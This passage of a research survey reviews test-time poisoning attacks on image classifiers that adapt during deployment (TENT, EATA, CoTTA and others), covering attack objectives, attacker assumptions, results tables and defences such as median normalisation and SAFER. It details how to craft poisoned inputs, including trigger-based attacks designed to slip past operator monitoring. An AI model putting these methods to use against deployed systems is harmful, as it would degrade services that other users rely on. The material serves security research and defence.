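A targeted attack can also make the model misclassify other pictures, which might alert the operator. Wu and colleagues added a term that keeps the loss on those pictures low. With this term and 40 malicious pictures, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C fell by only about two points, and the attack still succeeded more than 75% of the time.

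### What the attack assumes

In the main experiments, the attacker knows the network's current weights and can see the benign pictures in the batch before crafting the malicious ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that such an attacker could be a malicious insider. The attacker also needs the correct labels of the benign pictures to maximise their cross-entropy. The malicious pictures need only be valid images, with no limit on how far their pixels may change. The attacker does not need to have the original training data or know which adaptation method the network uses.

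Wu and colleagues relaxed some of these conditions for the targeted attack. On ImageNet-C, five malicious pictures with a budget of 32/255 did about as well as five unrestricted ones. With the usual budget of 8/255, the attack needed 32 pictures, or 16% of the batch, to succeed almost always. Twenty pictures with perturbations disguised as snow or fog succeeded in 64% of snow batches and 84% of fog batches when the network recomputed only its statistics.

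They also tested an attacker who cannot see the benign pictures and uses training images with similar noise instead. This attacker needs training data, which the main attack did not. With five malicious pictures, the success rate against TENT fell from 92% to 52%. It fell to 44% when the attacker also could not choose the victim's batch and had to spread identical malicious pictures through the whole stream. With ten malicious pictures, the rate was 92% in both cases. These percentages come from one type of corruption and only 25 batches, so each batch counts for four percentage points.

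### TePA: poisoning without seeing the model

*Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) assumes a much weaker attacker. The attacker knows which adaptation method the target uses and has pictures from a similar source to train a crafting model. The test-time poisoning attack, TePA, uses neither the target's weights nor its outputs.

Against TENT, the attacker perturbs a picture to make the crafting model as uncertain as possible:

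max over allowed δ of H(x + δ)

TENT lowers entropy, so this attack raises the loss that the target will try to reduce, much as adversarial poisons raise the training loss of a fixed crafting model. It requires no labels, but its formula doesn't include benign pictures, so the attacker can only hope that learning from high-entropy inputs will harm the model's answers on them. There was some reason to expect this. The survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) reports that work on EATA, a successor to TENT, had found that adapting on high-entropy samples can hurt performance.

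High entropy differs from high cross-entropy, since a confident wrong answer has a very high cross-entropy loss but almost no entropy. With ten classes, entropy peaks at ln 10, or 2.30, when all classes are equally probable. Its slope with respect to every logit is zero there, so a picture that reached the maximum on the target model would not change γ and β. Pictures crafted on another model presumably fall short of that maximum.

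Cong and colleagues used a perturbation limit of 32/255, four times the usual one, and 200 steps with momentum and random resizing to help the perturbations transfer. They crafted the poisoned images on a VGG-11 trained on downscaled ImageNet images and used them against ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. After 40 batches of 200 poisoned images, the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network using TENT fell by 12.5 points on foggy images and 15.2 points on low-contrast ones. Another network's accuracy fell by about 20 points. When only a fifth of the incoming data was poisoned, the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell by 2.9 to 11.6 points.

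These accuracy losses are smaller than those from the Distribution Invading Attack, and they reflect a different effect. Cong and colleagues tested accuracy on separate batches of benign pictures, from which TENT computes fresh statistics, so the damage came from lasting changes to γ and β. Wu and colleagues had left those changes out of their attack.

### Ten noisy pictures

The most striking result in the TePA experiments involved neither entropy nor a crafting model. Ten poisoned samples cut one network's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-100 images from 76.20% to 41.83%. The target used DUA, an adaptation method that processes one picture at a time, and the poison was plain Gaussian noise. (The paper's introduction attributes the drop to a different method, but the chart it comes from shows DUA.)

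DUA's update rule helps to explain why so few were enough. It keeps running values of μ and σ² and mixes in those of each new picture:

new value = (1 − m) · old value + m · value from the current picture

The share m starts at about 0.1 and declines towards 0.005. With the settings Cong and colleagues used, the first ten pictures together supply about 55% of the running values. Ten noisy pictures sent to a newly deployed model can therefore replace more than half of the values computed in training.

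The same rule lets the model recover, so an attacker who wants lasting damage has to keep sending poisoned images. On blurred CIFAR-10 images, 500 benign images brought accuracy back to about 66%, whether they followed 50 or 500 poisoned ones. When 500 poisoned images came after the 500 benign ones, accuracy was 44.4%.

Test-time training (TTT), an older method, was also vulnerable. It rotates each incoming image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trains the network to predict the angle. The correct angle is always known, so the attacker can maximise cross-entropy without a human label. One hundred images crafted this way lowered a network's accuracy on blurred CIFAR-10 images by 36.9 points, to 27.0%. Cong and colleagues say TTT is vulnerable because it updates the whole feature extractor rather than just the normalisation layers.

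Wu and colleagues harmed TTT without using optimisation. They turned 40 of every 200 pictures upside down, and the error on the benign pictures rose from 14.5% to 25.4%.

The attacks differ greatly in what the attacker must know:

| Requirement | Distribution Invading Attack | TePA against TENT | TePA against DUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target's current weights | Yes | No, a crafting model instead | No |
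| Other users' pictures | Yes, or similar ones | No | No |
| Correct labels of those pictures | Only to maximise their loss | No | No |
| The adaptation method | Only that it uses batch statistics | Yes | Yes |
| When the poison must arrive | In the victim's batch | Before the victim's batch | Before the victim's picture |

### The first defences

Going back to the training-time statistics would stop the Distribution Invading Attack, but it would also remove most of the reason for adapting. Wu and colleagues found that without batch statistics, the accuracy of TTA methods on corrupted images fell by roughly 15% to 50%. They proposed mixing the two sources instead:

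μ = τ · μ(training) + (1 − τ) · μ(batch)

The same formula applies to σ². Wu and colleagues recommend τ = 0.6. If the training mean is 0 and the training variance is 1 in the 200-picture example, the mixed mean is 0.2 and the mixed variance 2.88, and the layer turns a benign activation of 1 into 0.47 instead of 0.2. The attack distorts the later layers most, so they used only training statistics in those layers. On ImageNet-C with 20 malicious pictures, the two measures together lowered the targeted success rate by about 50 percentage points with little loss of accuracy.

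Starting from an adversarially trained network also helped defend against the attack. On ImageNet-C, it lowered the attack's success rate by about 80 percentage points with eight malicious images, but with 32, the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time.

Cong and colleagues had less success with defences that process the inputs. JPEG compression, coarser colours and random resizing all failed to protect a TTT network. JPEG compression had undone much of the protective noise in training sets, but it may have failed here partly because the budget was larger. Adversarial training prevented the damage, but it lowered the network's accuracy from the start and made each training epoch about 13 times as long.

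### Medians instead of means

*MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the batch mean with the median. An attacker can use one extreme value to move the mean any distance, but that value hardly moves the median. Park and colleagues prove that the median's shift stays bounded as long as fewer than half of the values are malicious.

MedBN still measures the spread with an average, the mean squared distance from the median. In the 200-picture example, if the benign activations follow a bell curve, the median is about 0.07 instead of 0.5, but the spread is still about 2.4. The layer turns the benign activation of 1 into about 0.38, which is better than 0.2 but far from 1.

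In practice the defence worked much better than this example suggests. Park and colleagues repeated the Distribution Invading Attack at the highest severity, with no limit on pixel changes. In these results the network recomputed only its statistics:

| Dataset and malicious share | Normalisation | Targeted success | Error under untargeted attack | Error without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, 20% | Mean | 83.9% | 31.0% | 14.9% |
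| CIFAR-10-C, 20% | Median | 19.2% | 22.3% | 15.2% |
| CIFAR-100-C, 20% | Mean | 91.8% | 59.8% | 40.1% |
| CIFAR-100-C, 20% | Median | 2.8% | 48.6% | 40.8% |
| ImageNet-C, 10% | Mean | 97.8% | 81.5% | 66.6% |
| ImageNet-C, 10% | Median | 0.4% | 69.7% | 69.6% |

The median nearly eliminated targeted attacks on two of the datasets. It was less effective against the loss-maximising version, which still added seven to eight points of error on the CIFAR sets. On ImageNet-C the attack added almost no error, but the median itself added three points. With Wu and colleagues' mixed statistics, targeted attacks still succeeded 33.9%, 16.6% and 32.2% of the time on the three datasets. Combining the mixed statistics with the median lowered these rates to 8.8%, 2.0% and 1.1%.

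Park and colleagues also tried measuring the spread with a median. In the example, ten extreme values would raise this measure only from 0.67 to 0.72. The median cut the success rate of targeted attacks on CIFAR-10-C to 2.9%, but the error on ImageNet-C without an attack rose to 85.1%, so they kept the average.

Filters that discard uncertain inputs, like the one in EATA, gave little protection against the Distribution Invading Attack because its malicious pictures tended to have low entropy. When 20% of the pictures in a batch were malicious, at least 15% of those that passed the filters were still malicious. The pictures TePA uses against TENT are designed to have high entropy, so such a filter should catch more of them, but Cong and colleagues did not test one.

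MedBN also resisted an attacker who knew only the network's initial weights. With TENT on CIFAR-10-C, targeted attacks succeeded 11.2% of the time, compared with 53.7% under ordinary normalisation. Park and colleagues then tested an attack adapted to the defence, adding a penalty that kept the median of the malicious activations close to the benign median, and success against MedBN fell from 18.4% to 7.5%. An adaptive attack that does worse than the standard one is weak evidence that the defence is robust, especially as the standard attack already took gradients through the median. A more demanding test would target the spread, which a single extreme picture can still inflate without limit.

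## 2024 to 2026: tests with weaker attackers

The Distribution Invading Attack relies on knowing the model's current weights and other users' pictures, and TePA's poison mostly arrived before the benign pictures. In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that such assumptions may exaggerate the danger. When they tested attacks without these assumptions, raising the cross-entropy loss of the attacker's pictures did almost no harm, on average, to predictions on other users' pictures, while two new objectives did much more.

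### What the attacker may know

In this test, the attacker can download the network the operator started from, which is realistic if the operator uses a well-known public model. The attacker can't see how the weights change afterwards or what pictures other users send, and has to attack while those users are sending them. Each query also updates the model, and many repeated queries could alert the operator, so every picture the attacker submits counts towards a fixed share of the stream.

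Su and colleagues placed the poisoned batches between benign ones, either at even intervals or in bursts. Benign images then no longer share batch statistics with malicious ones, which blocks the quickest way for the Distribution Invading Attack to work. The poisoned batches have to change the model in a way that persists into later batches.

The attacker is still strong in other respects. In the main experiments, it supplies half of the stream, knows the correct labels of those pictures, and can change any pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. That limit is more than nine times the usual 8/255, although Su and colleagues say the noise is hard to notice on heavily corrupted pictures.

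### Crafting poison on a copy

To craft poison without the live weights, the attacker keeps a copy of the original network and updates it after every poisoned batch. If the target returns probabilities p for a picture and the copy gives q, ten gradient steps on the copy reduce the batch average of

½ KL(p ‖ q) + ½ KL(q ‖ p)

Both terms are zero when the copy reproduces the target's answers. The attacker doesn't need to submit any picture twice, but the service has to return the probability of every label, not just the top label.

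The harm also has to spread from the attacker's pictures to pictures the attacker has never seen. Su and colleagues reasoned that this is more likely if both kinds produce similar features inside the network. At each layer, they fit a bell curve to the features of a picture before and after the perturbation, and penalise the difference between the two curves:

min over the poison, max over λ of [ attack loss + average over layers l of λₗ · KL(clean features ‖ poisoned features) ]

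For a single feature with a spread of 1, moving the mean by 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.005, while moving it by 2 gives 2. The multipliers λₗ start at zero and grow as long as the features differ, so the penalty becomes heavier over the 40 PGD steps.

### Two objectives

The high-entropy objective spreads the probability evenly over the wrong classes. It lowers the cross-entropy between the copy's prediction and a target that gives the correct class 0 and each of the other K − 1 classes 1/(K − 1), or 1/9 when there are ten classes. TePA also makes the model uncertain, but it may leave the correct class slightly more probable than the others, and a method that lowers entropy would then reinforce the right answer.

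A filter that skips uncertain pictures would block much of this poison, so the other objective is designed to produce confident errors. Su and colleagues found that plain loss maximisation tends to push pictures towards whichever wrong class the model already favours. Some adaptation methods, including EATA and ROID, give less weight to pictures from an over-represented class, which weakens poison made this way.

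Their balanced objective therefore keeps a running table of how much probability the model gives to each wrong class, on average, for pictures of each class. It uses the table to assign each class a different wrong label, favouring labels that already get high probability. If "dog" gets high probability for both cat and deer pictures, only one of the two classes is assigned that label. The attack then lowers the cross-entropy on the assigned label. Fowl and colleagues made their class-targeted poisons in much the same way, but with a fixed assignment.

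### The benchmark

Su and colleagues tested seven adaptation methods on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity. Five of them appear below. TTAC matches the features of incoming pictures to those of the training data, CoTTA learns from a slowly moving average of its own weights, and ROID keeps mixing the original weights back in. The figures are error rates on benign pictures, with poisoned batches at even intervals. Su and colleagues adapted the older attacks to the new rules, and MaxCE is PGD raising the cross-entropy loss of the attacker's own pictures:

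| Attack | TENT | EATA | TTAC | CoTTA | ROID | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.72% | 18.03% | 17.41% | 16.46% | 16.37% | 18.28% |
| MaxCE | 18.55% | 18.17% | 18.50% | 16.88% | 18.57% | 18.71% |
| Class-targeted poisons | 19.60% | 18.94% | 18.69% | 18.34% | 19.12% | 19.21% |
| Distribution Invading Attack | 26.04% | 18.94% | 18.56% | 17.72% | 17.77% | 20.05% |
| Unlearnable examples | 32.61% | 20.11% | 18.43% | 17.27% | 17.80% | 21.72% |
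| TePA | 33.78% | 23.37% | 17.75% | 16.57% | 18.76% | 21.73% |
| Balanced confident errors | 54.07% | 45.20% | 34.00% | 18.12% | 19.06% | 35.61% |
| High entropy, true class excluded | 73.86% | 29.73% | 18.67% | 17.54% | 17.00% | 36.25% |

Without adaptation, the network misclassified 43.81% of the pictures, so TENT under the high-entropy attack did worse than no adaptation at all. But the high average comes mostly from TENT and RPL, another simple self-training method. For the other five methods, the same attack raised the average error only from 17.4% to 21.5%. The error of CoTTA and ROID rose by less than three percentage points under every attack.

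The effect of an attack also depends on how much of the stream the attacker controls. When the attacker controlled 10% instead of half, the high-entropy attack still raised TENT's error from 20.72% to 39.20%, but the balanced attack raised EATA's error only from 17.99% to 22.20%.

On CIFAR-100-C, MaxCE even lowered TENT's error, from 60.25% without an attack to 42.36%. The error with no adaptation was 46.23%, so TENT's own updates were already harmful. MaxCE probably helped by replacing half of them with much weaker ones.

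On ImageNet-C, however, MaxCE was the strongest attack on CoTTA. It raised the error from 63.02% to 68.83%, while the balanced attack raised it to 66.40%. When the poison came in bursts, MaxCE raised the average error across the four methods tested there from 58.55% to 64.96%, second only to the high-entropy attack, which raised it to 68.07%. MaxCE is therefore a weak baseline for TENT, but not for every method and dataset.

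### Why a high loss on one picture does little to others

Su and colleagues plotted the features of poisons made by maximising cross-entropy and found them far from the features of benign pictures. A model that learns from such a poison changes its behaviour in a region where few benign pictures fall.

The kind of error matters as well. For illustration, take a classifier with two classes and let z be the difference between their logits. The probability of one class is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the slope of the entropy with respect to z has size

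|z| · p(1 − p)

At z = 1, where the model slightly favours one class, the gradient of the entropy with respect to z has size 0.197. At z = −10, where the model is almost certain of the other class, it is 0.00045, more than 400 times smaller. If p is the probability of the correct class, maximising cross-entropy pushes a picture towards the second case. TENT works by lowering entropy, which is already close to zero when the model is confidently wrong.

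A high-entropy poison avoids this problem as long as its top classes are not exactly tied. Lowering its entropy widens the leading class's small lead, and that class is probably wrong because the attack excludes the true class.

This account raises a question about the balanced attack, which also aims for confident errors. Su and colleagues' ablation helps to answer it. These are error rates on CIFAR-10-C for different ways of crafting the poison:

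| Weights used for crafting | Feature penalty | Balanced, TENT | Balanced, EATA | High entropy, TENT | High entropy, EATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 19.26% | 18.82% | 63.00% | 23.76% |
| Original | Yes | 38.09% | 23.28% | 37.27% | 20.79% |
| Updated copy | No | 20.22% | 20.16% | 72.77% | 21.93% |
| Updated copy | Yes | 54.07% | 45.20% | 73.86% | 29.73% |
| Live | Yes | 56.75% | 52.32% | 73.62% | 28.73% |

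Without the feature penalty, the balanced attack raised the error at most two points above MaxCE's, even though its errors were spread across classes. The penalty made it effective, presumably by keeping the poison closer to benign pictures and so less extreme. Against TENT, the high-entropy attack worked almost as well without the penalty, and when it used the original weights, the penalty weakened it. Attacks using the updated copy did nearly as well as those using the live weights, so hiding the live weights gives an operator little protection if the service returns probabilities.

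Su and colleagues had run MaxCE on the original weights without the penalty. When they used the updated copy and added the penalty, TENT's error rose from 18.55% to 23.61%, still far below the 54.07% under the balanced attack. The objective therefore accounts for much of the difference. AutoAttack, a stronger evasion attack, raised TENT's error to only 26.29% on CIFAR-10-C, and on ImageNet-C it did less damage on average than MaxCE.

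### Defences already present in adaptation methods

CoTTA and ROID were not designed to resist poisoning, so Su and colleagues added common features of adaptation methods to a simple entropy-minimising baseline to see which ones helped. Each row below keeps the features from the rows above it:

| Features added | Error, balanced attack | Error, high-entropy attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.07% | 73.86% |
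| Entropy threshold | 46.24% | 35.86% |
| Consistent answers on altered copies | 24.01% | 20.05% |
| Moving average of the weights | 20.22% | 19.76% |
| Random resets to the original weights | 20.41% | 20.30% |

The threshold excludes any picture whose entropy exceeds 5% of the maximum, or about 0.12 with ten classes. This blocks many high-entropy poisons but few confident errors. Consistency training alters each picture, for example by changing its colours, and trains the model to give the same answer for both versions. This disrupts perturbations that depend on exact pixel values. The moving average keeps 99.9% of its old value at each step, so a burst of bad updates changes it very little.

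Together these features brought the error back to about the 19.72% that TENT has without an attack. But the attacker did not adapt the poison to them, so the result doesn't show how well they would work against an attacker who knew about the defence.

### Resubmitting the model's own mistakes

Hoang, Vo and Do (2024), in *R.I.P*, removed the need for any model weights. Their attacker submits labelled pictures from one class, notes which ones the model gets wrong, and submits those again in later batches. The attack changes no pixels and uses only the model's final answers. It relies on self-training, in which the model treats its own answers, including wrong ones, as labels and becomes more confident in them.

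Hoang and colleagues ran the attack for 500 rounds with batches of 64 pictures. They repeated it for ten victim classes and averaged the error over all classes:

| Adaptation method | CIFAR-10-C, no attack | CIFAR-10-C, attack | CIFAR-100-C, no attack | CIFAR-100-C, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROID | 28.36% | 37.19% | 28.85% | 47.29% |
| TRIBE | 45.37% | 55.02% | 36.08% | 56.91% |
| EATA | 29.52% | 34.88% | 29.26% | 42.51% |
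| CoTTA | 31.05% | 34.17% | 42.62% | 43.83% |

On ImageNet-C the damage was smaller, with ROID's error rising from 70.61% to 75.36% and EATA's hardly changing.

In controlled tests, stronger augmentation made the attack more harmful, the opposite of Su and colleagues' finding. The two results are compatible because augmentation can destroy a finely tuned perturbation, but a naturally misclassified picture usually stays misclassified. The model then learns the same mistake from each altered copy. An operator who adds augmentation to stop crafted noise could therefore make this simpler attack more harmful.

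Hoang and colleagues go further and say that the attack can succeed only if the adaptation method uses random augmentation. Their own results contradict this, since EATA uses no random augmentation and still lost 13 points on CIFAR-100-C. Slower updates reduced the damage in their tests, which agrees with Su and colleagues. To carry out the attack, someone has to label the pictures or find the mistakes by hand, and then occupy the stream for a long time.

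### Attacks without the correct labels

*On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation* (Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues, 2025) relaxes only one condition of the Distribution Invading Attack, that the attacker knows the correct labels. The attacker can still see the benign pictures in the batch and, in the main tests, the current weights.

An attacker without the correct labels can use the model's own predictions instead. With 40 malicious pictures in a batch of 200 and a budget of 8/255, the Distribution Invading Attack raised TENT's error on CIFAR-10-C from 19.72% to 33.62% with correct labels, but only to 20.67% with predicted ones. Rifat and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the predicted labels. That explanation seems insufficient, because about 80% of the predictions were correct before the attack, so most of the labels should have been the same.

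Their Feature Collapse Attack measures damage from the features just before the final layer. It adjusts the malicious pictures to do three things to the benign ones:

- Move each picture's features away from the average for its predicted class.
- Move them towards the average for the whole batch, so that the classes become harder to separate.
- Make the features after adaptation differ as much as possible from those before it, with more weight on confident predictions.

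These goals come from neural collapse, the tendency of a well-trained network to gather the features of each class tightly around their average. The attack raised TENT's error to 37.95%, more than the version with correct labels did. The error was 33.11% with the third term alone and 23.03% with the other two together. On CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, TENT's error under the full attack was within half a percentage point of its error under the version with correct labels.

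The error on CIFAR-10-C was still 35.98% when the attacker used only the original weights. Knowing the labels or the live weights therefore matters less than Wu and colleagues' setup suggested. But this attacker still sees other users' pictures and shares a batch with them. Su and colleagues allowed neither, so the results don't show that their threat model is too cautious.

The attack also got past several defences. Its pictures had about the same entropy as benign ones, so entropy thresholds could not separate them. Rifat and colleagues report that MedBN, the median-based defence, was largely ineffective when the attacker crafted the pictures on a network with ordinary normalisation. Mixing in 80% of the training-time statistics lowered TENT's error under attack from 37.95% to 33.56%, but such mixing had helped much more against targeted attacks in 2023.

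### Poison that travels between devices

In federated learning, many devices update a shared model on their own data and send only the updates to a server, which averages them. *FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) studies devices that also adapt to unlabelled pictures while in use. A malicious device cannot alter another device's batch, but its poisoned update can enter the shared model.

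The attacker sees only the shared model θ that the server sends out in each round. From past rounds, the attacker estimates the average contribution u of the other devices, and predicts the next shared model as

θ + η · (u + the attacker's own update)

where η is the server's step size. The attacker then crafts pictures on this predicted model with Su and colleagues' objectives and a simpler version of their feature penalty.

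Iftee and colleagues tested ten devices, five of them malicious, with half of each malicious device's batch poisoned. With TENT and simple averaging on the server, the high-entropy attack lowered accuracy on the honest devices from 81.19% to 77.95% on CIFAR-10-C, and from 68.13% to 55.15% on CIFAR-100-C. MaxCE lowered it only to 81.02% and 66.64%. The balanced attack was almost as weak as MaxCE in these tests, even with the feature penalty.

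With CoTTA, the honest devices' accuracy fell from 81.61% to 74.82% on CIFAR-10-C, a larger drop than with TENT. Poisoning cannot explain all of that drop, because even when the devices shared no updates, the honest ones scored 78.45% in the attack experiment and 81.78% in the clean one. The two experiments evidently differed in some other way, perhaps in which pictures each device received. Within the attack experiment, sharing updates lowered the honest devices' accuracy by about 3.6 points with CoTTA and about 3.0 with TENT, compared with not sharing. On CIFAR-100-C, the same comparison shows drops of 11 and 12 points, so the damage there is much clearer.

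### Misclassifying only pictures with a trigger

An attack that ruins overall accuracy is easier to notice, and it gives the attacker little direct benefit. *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) studies an attacker who wants the model to give a chosen wrong label only to pictures that carry a trigger, such as a small patch or a faint striped pattern. The trigger could be a sticker on an object that another user photographs. The attacker knows the original weights but not the adaptation method or the other users' pictures.

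The attacker practises on pictures they already have, repeatedly dividing them into three groups that stand in for victims' pictures with the trigger, malicious helper pictures and ordinary users' pictures. One loss pushes predictions on the triggered pictures towards the chosen label, and another penalises any change in predictions on the ordinary ones. The gradients of these two losses conflicted in 99.9% of steps, and simply adding the losses gave a success rate of only 37.65% on CIFAR-10-C.

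Nguyen and Nguyen therefore give priority to the attack. Let a be the gradient of the attack loss and c the gradient of the stealth loss. They choose the step d that solves

max over d of [ min over w between 0 and 1 of (w·a + (1 − w)·c) · d ], with d close to a

The inner minimum is reached at the mixture of the two goals that d advances least. The measure of closeness penalises movement along the direction in which c differs from a. This raised the success rate, averaged over five adaptation methods, from 87.43% with the attack loss alone to 91.03%.

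With the striped trigger and a budget of 16/255, these are the success rates against TENT:

| Attack | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.85% | 0.07% | 0.00% |
| Su and colleagues' attack, adapted to triggers | 25.39% | 30.17% | 49.50% |
| Feature Collapse Attack, adapted to triggers | 54.80% | 45.81% | 92.08% |
| New attack | 89.59% | 66.93% | 96.79% |

The two older attacks succeeded less than 8% of the time on CIFAR-10-C before Nguyen and Nguyen adapted them. This is unsurprising, since neither attack originally used the trigger when crafting its poison.

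The new attack changed the mix of predicted labels much less than the Feature Collapse Attack did (a KL divergence of 0.006, compared with more than 0.03). By two other measures of stealth, though, it was about as noticeable as an attack that optimised only the attack loss. An operator who monitors only the mix of predicted labels could miss it, but the experiments don't show that it would evade broader checks.

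The attack still succeeded about 80% of the time against MedBN. CoTTA reduced its success to 13.60% with the striped trigger, but this rose to 41.44% when the attacker blurred, cropped and flipped the malicious pictures. Slow averaging, which CoTTA uses, is still the most consistent defence in these studies.

### Ensembles of altered views

Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, propose SAFER, a defence that can be added to an existing adaptation method. SAFER makes four randomly altered copies of each picture, applying at least one blur or similar filter to each copy. It then scores the reliability of all five views, including the original, by how well the network's features for each view correlate on average with those for the other four across the batch. It sets negative scores to zero, discards the least reliable view and averages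 the remaining predictions, weighted by score.

Suppose the original scores 0.1 and the copies 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. SAFER drops the original and gives the copies weights of 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20. The adaptation method then learns from the combined prediction. Filtering should weaken an attacker's perturbation in every copy, so the unfiltered original is likely to stand out.

Koziak and Guo attacked the stream with 20-step PGD that maximised cross-entropy on a separate surrogate model, at a budget of 8/255. Their main dataset, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and the network adapts to one style after training on the other three. These are TENT's average accuracies:

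| Defence | No attack | Half of the pictures attacked | All pictures attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.35% | 53.08% | 27.83% |
| JPEG compression | 84.59% | 80.12% | 75.82% |
| Plain average of the views | 84.34% | 80.39% | 76.78% |
| SAFER | 84.55% | 80.75% | 79.83% |

JPEG compression alone provides most of the improvement. When every picture is malicious, SAFER scores four points higher than JPEG compression and three points higher than a plain average of the same views. MedBN averages about 25% in that case, slightly below undefended TENT. This is unsurprising, because Park and colleagues' guarantee for the median requires a benign majority.

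These accuracies include the attacked pictures, and when every picture is attacked, there are no benign users to harm. SAFER's results are therefore mainly evidence that it resists transferred evasion attacks during adaptation. They provide much less evidence about whether it protects one user's pictures from another user's poison, which is what Su and colleagues' benchmark tests.

The defence takes roughly five times as much computation because it processes five views instead of one. It also lowered clean accuracy by about five points in two of the four styles in OfficeHome, a dataset of everyday objects. An adaptive version gives the original more weight when its features are more similar to those of the copies. On paintings in PACS, this raised TENT's clean accuracy from 80.06% to 82.60%, but lowered its accuracy under full attack from 71.74% to 48.44%.

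Koziak and Guo also tried an attack that averaged gradients over SAFER's random alterations, and it broke the defence. Athalye and colleagues had used the same method against randomised defences in 2018.
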